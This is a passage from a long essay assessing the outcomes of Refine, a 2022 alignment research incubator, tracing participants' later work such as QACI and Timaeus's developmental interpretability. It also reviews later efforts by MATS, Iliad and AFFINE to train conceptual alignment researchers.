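The plan has two serious gaps. First, the AI has to find Ana's file within a model of the whole world and tell it apart from backups and chance matches, since a mistake would put something else in charge. Orthogonal knew about this problem, and *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of its posts, has a heading for the "blob location problem". I think the second gap is larger. Developers do not write a goal into modern AI systems, so a perfect formal goal would be of little use to them without the second half of Leake's plan, which calls for a different kind of AI.

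QACI is clearly Leake's own proposal, with a body of posts and an organization behind it. It is harder to call it radically different, because it is a new way to do something that established researchers already wanted to do. The index presents QACI as a way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kosoy was also trying to define a goal mathematically and have an AI work out the details.

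### Gietelink Oldenziel and Timaeus

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed studying neural networks by watching structure form inside them during training. Planning for Timaeus had begun the month before, according to the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Announcing Timaeus*.

The agenda depends on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. A network can fit its training data in many ways, and the theory says which of them a Bayesian learner (one that spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network) will favor. For n training examples, the learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of roughly

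F = nL + λ log n.

L is the average error of the solution. The learning coefficient λ measures its complexity, and is low if many small changes to the network leave the solution working about as well. In an invented example, a rough rule has L = 0.50 and λ = 2, while an exact method has L = 0.49 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, the rough rule scores about 514 and the exact method 559, so the learner gives more weight to the rough rule, which has the lower score. With 10,000 examples, the scores are about 5,018 and 4,992, so it gives more weight to the exact method. The weight shifts quite suddenly, at about 7,100 examples. This is called a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

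Timaeus hoped that many important structures in real networks form this way. If so, developers might be able to detect when a dangerous ability or a bad value appears, and prevent it. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the group said the strongest criticism of its agenda was that nobody knew how common phase transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. It also warned that the research could speed up AI capabilities.

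A reader of the announcement doubted that anyone had even shown such transitions outside toy networks. The error curves of larger networks often fall in steps, but a step can also appear when a network learns several parts of a skill separately. The reply explained that the term can mean either that training moves quickly from one region of solutions to another, or that the learner's belief shifts at some amount of data, as in the example above. Researchers had evidence for the second kind of transition in small models, but the reply conceded that nobody had yet established it in larger ones.

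Two of the researchers Shimi had lined up to judge Refine supported this agenda. Hubinger was one of the main funders of the group's first grant of $142,000 and became an adviser. In a later comment on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. She liked its attempt to understand deep learning directly with a powerful mathematical tool, and its balance of theory and experiment.

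The agenda has done well since. In a summary of 2024 on Murfet's Alignment Forum page, Timaeus reported that a series of papers had confirmed key predictions of the theory and that its methods now worked on models with billions of parameters. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute launched a larger nonprofit, Sequent, which they wanted to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a startup was already called Sequent, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding for Resolution and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs.

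That is a lot of money for a theory of alignment, but it doesn't prove the theory works. In the launch post, *Sequent*, the founders wrote that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies train their most advanced models. They thought developers might be able to use singular learning theory to decide when to intervene in training, but would need other research to decide what behavior to aim for.

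The agenda also isn't Gietelink Oldenziel's own in the sense Refine intended. Timaeus credits Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured position to work on it, with establishing it. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote the 2023 post with Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden but, unlike them, is not on Resolution's founding team.

Like the person Shimi was looking for, Murfet brought in ideas that hardly anyone in alignment knew. But he already had years of expertise in the relevant mathematics. His case supports what one reader of the April 2022 call recalled, that people carry skills into a new field only after mastering an old one.

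### What a language model believes about its source

Gietelink Oldenziel also contributed to a second line of research, as the fourth of five authors on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines what a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has to keep track of to predict text well. It uses computational mechanics, a theory from physics about the limits of prediction.

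Their simplest example is a machine that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows this rule still has to work out where in the cycle the machine is, and starts by giving each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, the machine has just produced either its fixed 0, which had a prior probability of 1/3, or a random 0, which had 1/6. The observer should therefore be two-thirds confident that the fixed 1 comes next. If the next digit is another 0, the first one must have been the random digit, and the observer knows the position for certain.

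The set of probabilities at each step is a belief state. Two belief states can give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for later ones. After "01" and after "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75 percent chance of being 1 in the second. Developers train a transformer to predict only the next token, so it was unclear whether the network would represent these cases differently.

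Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from machines like this one. They calculated the correct belief state for every possible input and looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to those states. For a machine with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers found nearly the same fractal in a flat slice of the network's 64-dimensional activity, and it emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so the fitting method had not created it.

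Many of a second machine's belief states gave the same odds for the next token. In the transformer trained on that machine, distances between belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in distances inside the network, while next-token odds explained only 31 percent. The network evidently kept information about tokens beyond the next one. The researchers couldn't find this structure in any single layer, but they found it in all the layers combined.

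These experiments used machines with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Natural language would involve more states than the network has room to represent, so a model would have to compress its beliefs somehow. The researchers also didn't test whether the network uses the structure they found to update its beliefs.

Shai and Paul Riechers pursue this research at their organization, Simplex. Shai and a co-author both listed PIBBSS as an affiliation. Shimi had said that PIBBSS aimed for a diversity of people, not necessarily new approaches, but it contributed to a new approach here.

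According to Gietelink Oldenziel, the Timaeus and Simplex agendas both started from a sophisticated mathematical framework inherited from an older scientist, Watanabe for Timaeus and the physicist James Crutchfield for Simplex. This is nearly the opposite of Refine's idea that newcomers find new angles by keeping away from mentors.

### Conferences and training

By mid-2024 Gietelink Oldenziel was also organizing events. In June, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited people to ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment. Over the next year and a half, Gietelink Oldenziel announced a second ILIAD conference and two meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University on LessWrong.

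Iliad is now an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment. It planned four teaching courses of three or four weeks for August to November 2026, and a mentored three-month fellowship that pays $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength, according to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*. It then added three more fellowship cohorts for the same year. *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* gives short timelines as the reason to bring people into the field sooner. In another post from 2026, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that superintelligence by Christmas was possible if companies kept racing.

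### Shimi and Conjecture after Refine

Shimi had ended Refine to concentrate on his epistemology team, but Conjecture was changing direction at about the same time. Outside critics who reviewed the company in 2023 wrote that its original research agenda, which had included epistemology, ended in November 2022, the month of Shimi's post-mortem. If they were right, he gave up Refine for work that the company was moving away from, although his team could still have continued under the new agenda. The critics said only that Shimi was now pursuing different projects.

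Under its new agenda, cognitive emulation, Conjecture wanted to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason roughly the way people do. A hypothetical system for approving loans would follow the same steps as a loan officer, and a bank could check each one. An ordinary model might make equally good decisions for reasons nobody can follow. Bricman's representational tethers had a similar aim.

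The critics thought cognitive emulation looked extremely difficult, but they could not assess it properly because Conjecture withheld the details under a policy against spreading potentially dangerous research. They wrote that all of the earlier work combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. Conjecture saw a draft and accepted some of their criticisms but not others. The company had raised about $10 million and had at least 22 employees. Several of its researchers who studied the inner workings of models left after it changed direction.

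The critics gave Refine only a short paragraph. They described its purpose and wrote that it did not seem to have achieved its goals, relying on Shimi's own retrospective rather than an independent assessment of the cohort. They also mentioned that Conjecture was acting as a fiscal sponsor (a legal and financial home) for MATS and ARENA in London, so the company was still helping to train alignment researchers, but through programs that other people designed.

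In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. The roadmap was still the newest article on the company's website in January 2026. The company may have had less to announce, or it may simply have stopped posting announcements there.

Shimi ended Refine partly because he expected the epistemology team to achieve more than another cohort would. Judging that choice fairly would require comparing the team's results with the participants' later work, so Leake's and Gietelink Oldenziel's careers alone are not enough to tell whether he chose well.

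### Whether the score changes

The table uses Shimi's original target and the two milder standards from the 2024 discussion. The open entries for Bricman, Chin and Linsefors are not a judgment on anything they have done since. Linsefors, for instance, has been a mentor at AFFINE, a later training program.

| Participant | A radically different agenda of their own (Shimi) | A direction of their own, including variations (Collman) | Progress toward a promising new direction, as established researchers see it (TsviBT) |
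|---|---|---|---|
| Leake | Own agenda, but probably not radically different | Yes | Open |
| Gietelink Oldenziel | No, since Murfet established the agenda | Partly, as a co-author | Probably, as part of a group |
| Bricman | Open | Open | Open |
| Chin | Open | Open | Open |
| Linsefors | Open | Open | Open |

By the original target, I would still count no clear successes, with Leake the closest. Someone who thinks QACI differs enough from Kosoy's work and from CEV could reasonably count one. Because the group was so small, the evidence about Refine depends heavily on what "radically different" means. For someone who began by thinking success rates of 2 percent and 20 percent equally likely, counting one success instead of none would lower the probability of the 2 percent rate from about 73 percent to about 18 percent.

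Applying Collman's standard changes the assessment less than one might expect. If Leake was one of the two participants Shimi had already credited with a research bet of their own, QACI shows that the bet lasted beyond the program, but the number of participants with such a bet stays at two.

Gietelink Oldenziel's case is the hardest to score. He helped launch an agenda that was new to alignment, had the support of two of Refine's intended judges, Kosoy and Hubinger, and attracted serious funding. An organization that wanted more new agendas in the field should be pleased with that. He gets little credit under Shimi's target only because the target was an agenda of one's own. But Kosoy and Hubinger were judging the work of a group, so their approval is weak evidence of how much any one member contributed.

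### How much of this Refine caused

Only one of the five participants was relatively new to alignment when Refine began, so Leake, Gietelink Oldenziel, or both had already engaged seriously with the field.

Refine plausibly contributed to Leake's later work. Leake was writing about formal goals during the program, had a mentor to discuss them with, and announced an organization built around them about half a year afterward. Refine deserves a good deal of credit for QACI if Leake first worked it out during those three months, but if Leake already had the main idea, the program mostly provided time, money and criticism. Leake's September 2022 post used Kosoy's proposal rather than QACI as its example, which weakly suggests that QACI was not yet finished.

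Refine probably had little effect on whether developmental interpretability came to exist. Watanabe developed the theory, Murfet came up with the plan for applying it to alignment, and neither took part in the program. Refine may have helped Gietelink Oldenziel join their work. His last post from the program was about what had helped him write more, and nine months later he co-wrote the post that introduced the agenda.

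The link to Iliad seems more likely to me, though the evidence is circumstantial. Besides running courses and conferences, Iliad hopes to incubate new research bets like Timaeus and Simplex, and Refine also used the term "research bets". But Iliad puts mathematical ability ahead of unusual ideas when it selects people. Its courses also begin with a broad tour of the field, which Shimi wrote in his post-mortem that he wished he had given his cohort.

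## Later attempts to train conceptual researchers, 2023 to 2026

Refine trained five people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training in the field, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish an AI safety research fellowship in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, which Shimi had hoped would adopt some of Refine's ideas, also grew, and its staff twice interviewed people who hire and fund researchers. In 2024 the interviewees had little use for newcomers with new agendas, but by late 2025 many expected that to change.

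### What safety teams wanted in 2024

yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours, and everyone spoke anonymously. The MATS staff sorted researchers into rough types, and mentioned Shimi's mosaics and palimpsests as an earlier attempt at the same thing:

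- A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to experiment and chooses research directions on the basis of original ideas.
- An Iterator is a strong experimenter who works in fast feedback loops, often within an agenda that someone else started.
- An Amplifier knows enough to follow the research but contributes mainly by managing people and projects.

Christiano and Hubinger, two of the five researchers Shimi held up as models, are among the examples of Connectors. But the label covers a narrower group than Shimi had in mind, because most Connectors can design and run experiments. The MATS staff thought there were few jobs or grants for theorists whose work has little to do with current AI methods.

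Organizations with fewer than ten employees and safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators most. Organizations of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers most, and none of these groups put Connectors first. In the discussion of the study, one of its authors recalled that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

Small organizations valued additional Connectors less because most had formed around one Connector's vision, and a second would have brought a different one. When MATS staff asked an interviewee whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many people's ideas weren't. Academics valued Connectors more because they wanted research that relates today's systems to the older literature on AI.

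Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Shimi had argued for nearly the opposite in 2022. If there had been a second Refine, a graduate with the kind of agenda he hoped for would probably have found it harder to get a grant in 2024 than someone proposing a modest extension of existing work.

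One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organizations would need. That is a large omission for anyone interested in new agendas, because people who have one often have to start an organization to pursue it, as Leake did.

### Slow to develop and hard to recognize

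Someone with proven technical ability, given a problem and some support, can fairly soon work through a backlog of experiments as an Iterator. A Connector first has to absorb many different models of the problem. yams and colleagues thought people get better at reasoning about AI safety only by doing a lot of it, preferably in regular debate with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare. Interviewees repeatedly said that running experiments and reading were not enough. Training many Connectors would therefore take a lot of experienced researchers' time and produce few results along the way.

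Wide reading outside the field may also matter. Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he once asked Buck Shlegeris, another of the study's examples of a Connector, how he would make more people like himself. Shlegeris said he would probably have them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, an answer Shimi would have liked. But Kidd added that Shlegeris mostly trains Iterators as a mentor at MATS.

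It is also hard to tell in advance who will become a good Connector. Employers can learn something about an Iterator from past papers, code and timed tests, but people often recognize a Connector's potential only once that person is contributing, or at least talking regularly with others in the field. A few interviewees trusted programming tests or measures of general intelligence. The most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

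A method quicker than weeks of conversation would struggle to select good candidates. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them could become good Connectors. Using written applications, reviewers correctly select 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly select 10 percent of the others. They end up with 16 good candidates and 98 poor ones, so only 14 percent of those selected are good. If weeks of conversation cut the wrong selections to 1 percent of the others, the share would rise to about 62 percent, but no group of experts can spend weeks with 1,000 applicants. Shimi chose the Refine cohort from applications and a work task.

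MATS also had little time for training, so it chose people who needed little more of it. Its research phase lasts ten weeks, while most people take years to acquire the skills to contribute. According to yams and colleagues, the program therefore relies heavily on selection. They found it more reliable to accept applicants who were 90 percent of the way there than to train even a fast learner from the beginning. Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for people it can quickly turn into research leads, not those who would gain most from the program.

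Refine's loop of proposing and criticizing ideas also lasted ten weeks. Shimi had ranked understanding of alignment last among his criteria, and he hoped participants would develop original agendas from their own starting points. MATS expected less of its participants, who were further along when they started.

Shimi's post-mortem had recommended more structured teaching, though the experience of MATS gives some reason for caution. Its participants valued seminars and assigned readings less in the third round, when they were compulsory, than in the next two, when they were optional. But MATS had selected these participants for being nearly ready, and they had a mentor's project waiting for them. Chin, who was still working out what the problem was during Refine, might have gained more from a compulsory course. The ratings also measure how much participants valued the teaching, which can differ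 from how much they learned.

For Connectors, yams and colleagues recommended that MATS act as a residency rather than a bootcamp. Connectors would direct their own development and have frequent contact with other researchers, and MATS would put little weight on their short-term output. For the program as a whole, yams and colleagues recommended favoring Iterators, because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

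### What the alumni figures measure

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80 percent of alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10 percent founded an AI safety organization. Another count, of several programs, also comes to around 80 percent, but the person who made it gave several reasons to distrust it.

Neither figure counts conceptual researchers separately. The share of founders comes closest, because small research organizations tend to form around one person's ideas, but a founder may not have a new research agenda. For example, MATS alum Claire Short founded Athena, a mentorship program for women.

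Careful selection also makes the figures hard to interpret. Suppose 65 percent of the people a program accepts would have ended up working in AI safety anyway. An 80 percent placement rate would then mean the program changed the careers of 15 percent of its participants. A program that accepted complete beginners and placed only 40 percent of them might have changed more careers. MATS has published evidence that it makes a considerable difference to participants' careers, but this evidence covers AI safety careers generally rather than conceptual research specifically.

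MATS never promised to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and nobody seems to have asked how many of its alumni have one, so there is no figure to compare with Refine's 0 out of 5.

### Whether hiring demand shows what the field needs

The 2024 study was first posted on LessWrong with a title that referred to the talent needs of technical AI safety. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) took this to mean what the world needs to align AGI. Kidd replied that it meant the jobs and grants open to talented people, and that the study did not try to say which ones should exist. Benson-Tilsen accepted that he had misread the phrase, but suggested a title that limited the study to hiring for research within the current paradigm. Another commenter thought many readers would misread the original title, and MATS later changed it.

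They also disagreed about substance. Benson-Tilsen thought the main way to help AGI alignment directly was to find novel ideas outside the current approaches. He wanted the field to encourage its most capable newcomers to look for such ideas, but thought its money, attention and opportunities for collaboration were steering them away from that search. His impression was that only a couple of years earlier, nearly all the experts would have agreed that their own plans would not work. If so, they needed newcomers to try something else more than they needed help carrying out those plans.

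Kidd replied that MATS largely disagreed about where the most useful help would come from, as its choice of mentors showed. MATS had supported fairly theoretical agendas, including Kosoy's and Wentworth's, and wanted to go on supporting new ideas as far as it could, "but we aren't Refine". He also thought the study had exposed a flaw in Benson-Tilsen's advice, since a newcomer who followed it would find few mentors, jobs or grants and would take a long time to become useful. He said anyone who disliked this situation could found an organization, publish a concrete agenda or lobby the funders.

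Collman sided with Benson-Tilsen. He pointed out that MATS's choices show what it prefers under its present funding and incentives, and that nobody knows what it would do without them. He did not want MATS to become Refine, but he thought Kidd had merely stated that MATS was doing something else and had not said why. In his view, MATS had more influence over funders than most organizations and should use it to argue for what it considered most important. He also suspected that nobody had the full-time job of working out what the field should look like.

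To show why demand might mislead, Collman imagined a field with 10,000 researchers who study the inner workings of models and 10 who study the foundations of agency. The larger group would have nearly all the jobs, funding and concrete suggestions for further work, and most of its members would call their own direction the most promising. If every ten researchers created one opening for a newcomer, there would be 1,000 openings in the larger group and one in the smaller. A program that trained people to fill those openings would keep the ratio at a thousand to one, however promising the smaller group's work was.

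Employers' wishes are somewhat informative, because people who run research groups know what is slowing them down. A newcomer who joins a group also gets experience that is hard to acquire alone. Kidd told Haimes that lab heads, and the people he considers the clearest examples of Connectors, say they already have more than enough ideas and need people to carry them out. When others tell him that all the current ideas are bad and the field needs radically new ones, he asks how they would recognize a good idea. He thinks their arguments against current work are so general that they could be used against anything.

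Refine had no good answer to that question, because it relied on Shimi's judgment to decide which ideas stayed open.

But the lab leaders' claims that they have enough ideas are weak evidence on the main dispute. A leader who believes in a mistaken agenda will make the same claim, and ask for more people to carry the agenda out, just as a leader with a correct one would.

Haimes raised a related worry about how MATS chooses its mentors. Kidd had assembled a selection committee of the experts whom the program's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), consulted or would consult about its own grants, and Haimes saw this as a warning sign. Kidd answered that for at least two and a half years MATS had made these choices without consulting the funder. In the latest round he described, 275 people applied to be mentors, 30 advisers reviewed the applications, and MATS rejected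 about 80 percent. It accepted the top tenth and rejected roughly the bottom 40 percent outright. Among the rest, it deliberately boosted some less popular agendas, and Kidd said a program might want as many as 20 long shots.

This partly answers Collman, because it means the program does not simply copy the job market. But every long shot is an agenda that some mentor already has, so a newcomer whose idea fits no mentor's work still has to drop it or go elsewhere.

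The argument was also about experiments. Benson-Tilsen compared most current research to the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A commenter who favored experiments expected the most useful results to come from people who try something simple, get a surprising answer and investigate it. The commenter asked how a theorist gets feedback from reality. Benson-Tilsen answered that human minds are the only minds there are, that people can study them by thinking carefully about their own thinking, and that theorists can also show by argument that a whole class of approaches will fail. The commenter did not trust introspection, and doubted that anyone could know which parts of the problem would be hardest before seriously attempting it.

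They disagreed mainly about how similar today's language models are to the systems that might be dangerous later. Benson-Tilsen did not think language models are minds, so he expected to learn little about minds from them. If he is wrong, experiments can frequently correct a new Connector's mistakes, which makes training Connectors much easier. Otherwise, new Connectors depend on criticism from people who may share their blind spots.

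### Three years of funding, or a PhD

Benson-Tilsen wanted a capable young person to be able to tell a funder that they planned to spend three years thinking about alignment from scratch, and to get a year's salary with a review at the end. He assumed that this was very hard to do in 2024. He thought funders relied on people they trusted, whose sense of what was important came from thousands of small remarks in the community. Because almost everybody talked about existing approaches, supporting a young person without a plan felt unimportant. Few people then asked for such support, so it looked as though nobody wanted it.

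The sums are small by the standards of the field. Funding one person for three years would cost $180,000 at the $60,000 a year that the LTFF once paid Shimi. If one person in ten produced a valuable new agenda, each agenda would cost $1.8 million, or less if the yearly reviews ended some grants early. Resolution's base grant of $108 million could fund 600 people for three years at that rate.

Kidd was not sure that stipends of one to three years with no questions asked would be a good use of money, even if he had much more to give away. Recipients would also need mentors, a way to tell whether they were making progress, and perhaps access to the most advanced models. He thought Benson-Tilsen was more or less describing an exploratory PhD. A doctoral student has funding for three to five years and, with a relaxed supervisor, can work on nearly anything, which leaves time to try two or more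 risky agendas. Kidd had money to distribute through the funding platform Manifund, and offered to consider applications from anyone who wanted to do such a PhD.

Benson-Tilsen thought this would suit only people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor. Doctoral students need publications, and reviewers do not judge whether an idea helps with the core of alignment. He examined the conditions of one fellowship for PhD students in AI safety. Applicants need a technical description of their proposed research and a supervisor who will confirm support for it, and fellows submit a one-page progress report every year. He called the supervisor requirement extremely reasonable but still saw it as a major problem, because he suspected professors would promise support just to get the funding. Requiring a technical description made no sense to him, because he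 wanted to fund research that nobody could describe yet.

Benson-Tilsen and Collman also looked at a list of professors who might supervise such a student. Benson-Tilsen knew a little about roughly a dozen of them and guessed that "1.5ish" would really support open-ended work. David Krueger, whose lab ran the cheese experiment, accounted for 0.7 of that. Collman would have recommended three or four people on the list, provided they agreed at the start that the student could publish little or nothing. About ten more seemed possible to him but probably not great. He thought most of the others had written nothing to suggest they knew what the core problems were.

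Collman could more easily imagine a useful PhD in mathematics than in machine learning. He understood why a student might take any PhD for stable funding, but he thought it made no sense for a funder who wanted new approaches to the core problems to pay for a place with the wrong incentives.

Murfet is the best evidence for Kidd's suggestion, since his new agenda grew out of his years in academic mathematics. But he already had that expertise when he turned to alignment, and he didn't need a supervisor's permission. His career suggests that funders might look for people at the end of their academic training as well as at the beginning.

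Kidd also said he would consider funding anyone who wanted to restart Refine or something like it. Benson-Tilsen liked the idea but thought people need about ten times as long to get going on conceptual directions. Ten times Refine's three months is two and a half years, close to the three years he wanted funders to pay for. His figure was a guess, as are nearly all estimates of how long a conceptual researcher takes to develop. They are based on experience and interviews, because nobody has followed a group of newcomers long enough to measure it.

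### The interviews of late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and described the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Organizations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. MATS now thought that producing people who set research agendas might be more valuable than producing more people to work on existing ones.

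That is a considerable change in eighteen months, though some of it may come from MATS's new description of a Connector. In 2024 a Connector linked theory to experiment, and in the later study Connectors created entirely new research paradigms. Teichman's impression was that large AI companies now wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good judgment about what to work on. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, he said that MATS had not formally checked, but he thought they had been right in direction.

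If a Connector takes three years to develop, anyone ready by the end of 2027 had to start by the end of 2024, when MATS was recommending that its own program favor Iterators and funders were asking for fewer new agendas. Current demand is a reasonable guide for training people who become useful in months, but a poor one for training people who take years, particularly since the 2024 interviewees had not agreed about what the field would need later.

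In 2025, organizations mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others. Without enough supervisors to train juniors, they hired people who already worked independently, and relied on references from researchers they trusted. Employers in the MATS study said that fellowship projects of about three months were often too short to show whether someone could work well without close supervision. Some also suggested four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research and show only who fits a particular organization.

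Shimi judged after three months whether his participants had independent agendas. The evidence from these employers suggests that three months is often too short to tell even who can work independently on an ordinary project.

### A month without required output

In 2026, AFFINE ran a seminar for people who wanted to understand the hardest parts of the alignment problem. Thirty participants, mostly with backgrounds in science or engineering, spent a month together. Some knew much more about alignment than others. Nineteen people mentored for all or part of the seminar, including Kosoy, Ngo and Linsefors, who had been in Refine's cohort, and Collman also helped.

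The organizers argued that funding and status reward work that others can easily assess, and that most training programs expect results within months. They thought that in a field without settled foundations, people can reliably produce such results only by accepting somebody's framing of the problem too early. So they asked for no papers, posts or proposals. Shimi had tried to keep evaluation out of Refine while it ran, but he set days for publishing.

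To avoid depending on a few mentors, participants taught each other, using an app where anyone could list topics they were willing to explain and others could book a session. The organizers believed that explaining an idea forces people to rework it, and they did not think a close relationship with one mentor encourages the initiative that original work needs. They reported that participants learned mostly from each other. The weakness of this method is that thirty newcomers can pass on a misunderstanding as easily as an insight. For instance, a peer who shared Chin's early misunderstanding of the problem would not have corrected him. The mentors' talks and individual meetings gave some protection against this.

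AFFINE's organizers had trouble convincing participants that nobody was judging them. Participants assumed there was a hidden standard and tried to meet it. Telling them the aim directly eventually worked. They were there to do ambitious theoretical work, which excluded experiments and anything they could make much progress on in a month, and they only had to look in roughly the right direction. The organizers could not measure whether participants then thought more freely, but they believed so and cited the number of whiteboards participants had filled.

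One month after the seminar, participants answered a survey. On a scale of one to ten, they gave these average ratings:

- how strongly they would recommend the seminar: 9.1
- its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem: 8.6
- its long-term effect on their productivity: 8
- its long-term effect on their mental state: 8.1

Participants were still in touch with an average of 7.3 other people from the seminar. The organizers joked that the numbers don't matter and that staring at them for long is a way of fooling oneself. They are right to be careful, because a month is too soon to judge a long-term effect and there was no comparison group. People who have just spent a month among new friends also tend to rate it highly, and Refine's participants had been enthusiastic too.

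Some participants planned to work on policy or public communication rather than research. The organizers at first considered this a flaw, but these participants said the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about policy, so the organizers decided to include such people deliberately in future. Shimi, by contrast, had counted a participant's move into field-building as a failure to meet his aim.

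AFFINE also made an argument about timing, based on how quickly AI models were improving at precisely stated problems with checkable answers, such as programming and technical mathematics. Abram Demski, a mentor, said Anthropic's Claude 4.8 let him keep making progress in a way he couldn't before. The organizers found the company's Fable model another large improvement in mathematics. They expected AI systems to remain worse at problems that nobody has yet framed properly, and pointed out that it is hard to judge work you could not do yourself. Progress would then depend on people who can find the right questions and recognize a bad answer.

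This agrees with what employers had told MATS a few months earlier, even though most of them did a very different kind of research. Both claims are still forecasts. Developers have found it easiest to train models on tasks where they can check answers automatically, but that doesn't show that models will stay poor at framing problems. The argument also weakens the case for training researchers slowly, because if AI systems improve fast enough to make good questions so valuable, someone who needs three years to learn to ask them may be ready too late.

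| Program | Length | Mentoring | Who gets in | What the organizers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 3 months | One generalist mentor | Resourceful people with unusual ideas | New agendas: 0 of 5 |
| MATS | 10-week research phase, with an extension for some | A mentor with an agenda, plus a research manager | People close to ready, whom the mentors choose | 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety |
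| AFFINE, 2026 | 1 month | 19 mentors and teaching by peers | Mostly people with a science or engineering background | Participants' own ratings |
| Iliad fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | Mentored | People with high estimated mathematical ability | No results yet |

None of these programs solved the problem of recruiting from distant disciplines, which Shimi had identified in November 2022. Kidd says MATS values different backgrounds, but the program prefers people who are nearly ready, which favors those who already know the field. AFFINE's participants came mostly from technical subjects. Kidd also helped fund PIBBSS, which Shimi had hoped would do better.

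AFFINE planned a second seminar for as early as the end of 2026. It would start with the hard problems and the faults in existing models of them, close to what Shimi wished he had done at Refine. It would have fewer scheduled sessions, a mentor each participant could turn to for open-ended advice, and practice in which one person proposes a solution and another tries to break it. The organizers also planned a fellowship for longer periods of thought, which would be closer to what Benson-Tilsen had asked for.

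The seminar could help AFFINE choose the fellows, because a month of conversation with several experienced researchers is very close to the method that the 2024 interviewees trusted most for recognizing Connectors. But participants would then have good reason to think they were being judged, and the organizers would have to find another way to persuade them to stop performing.
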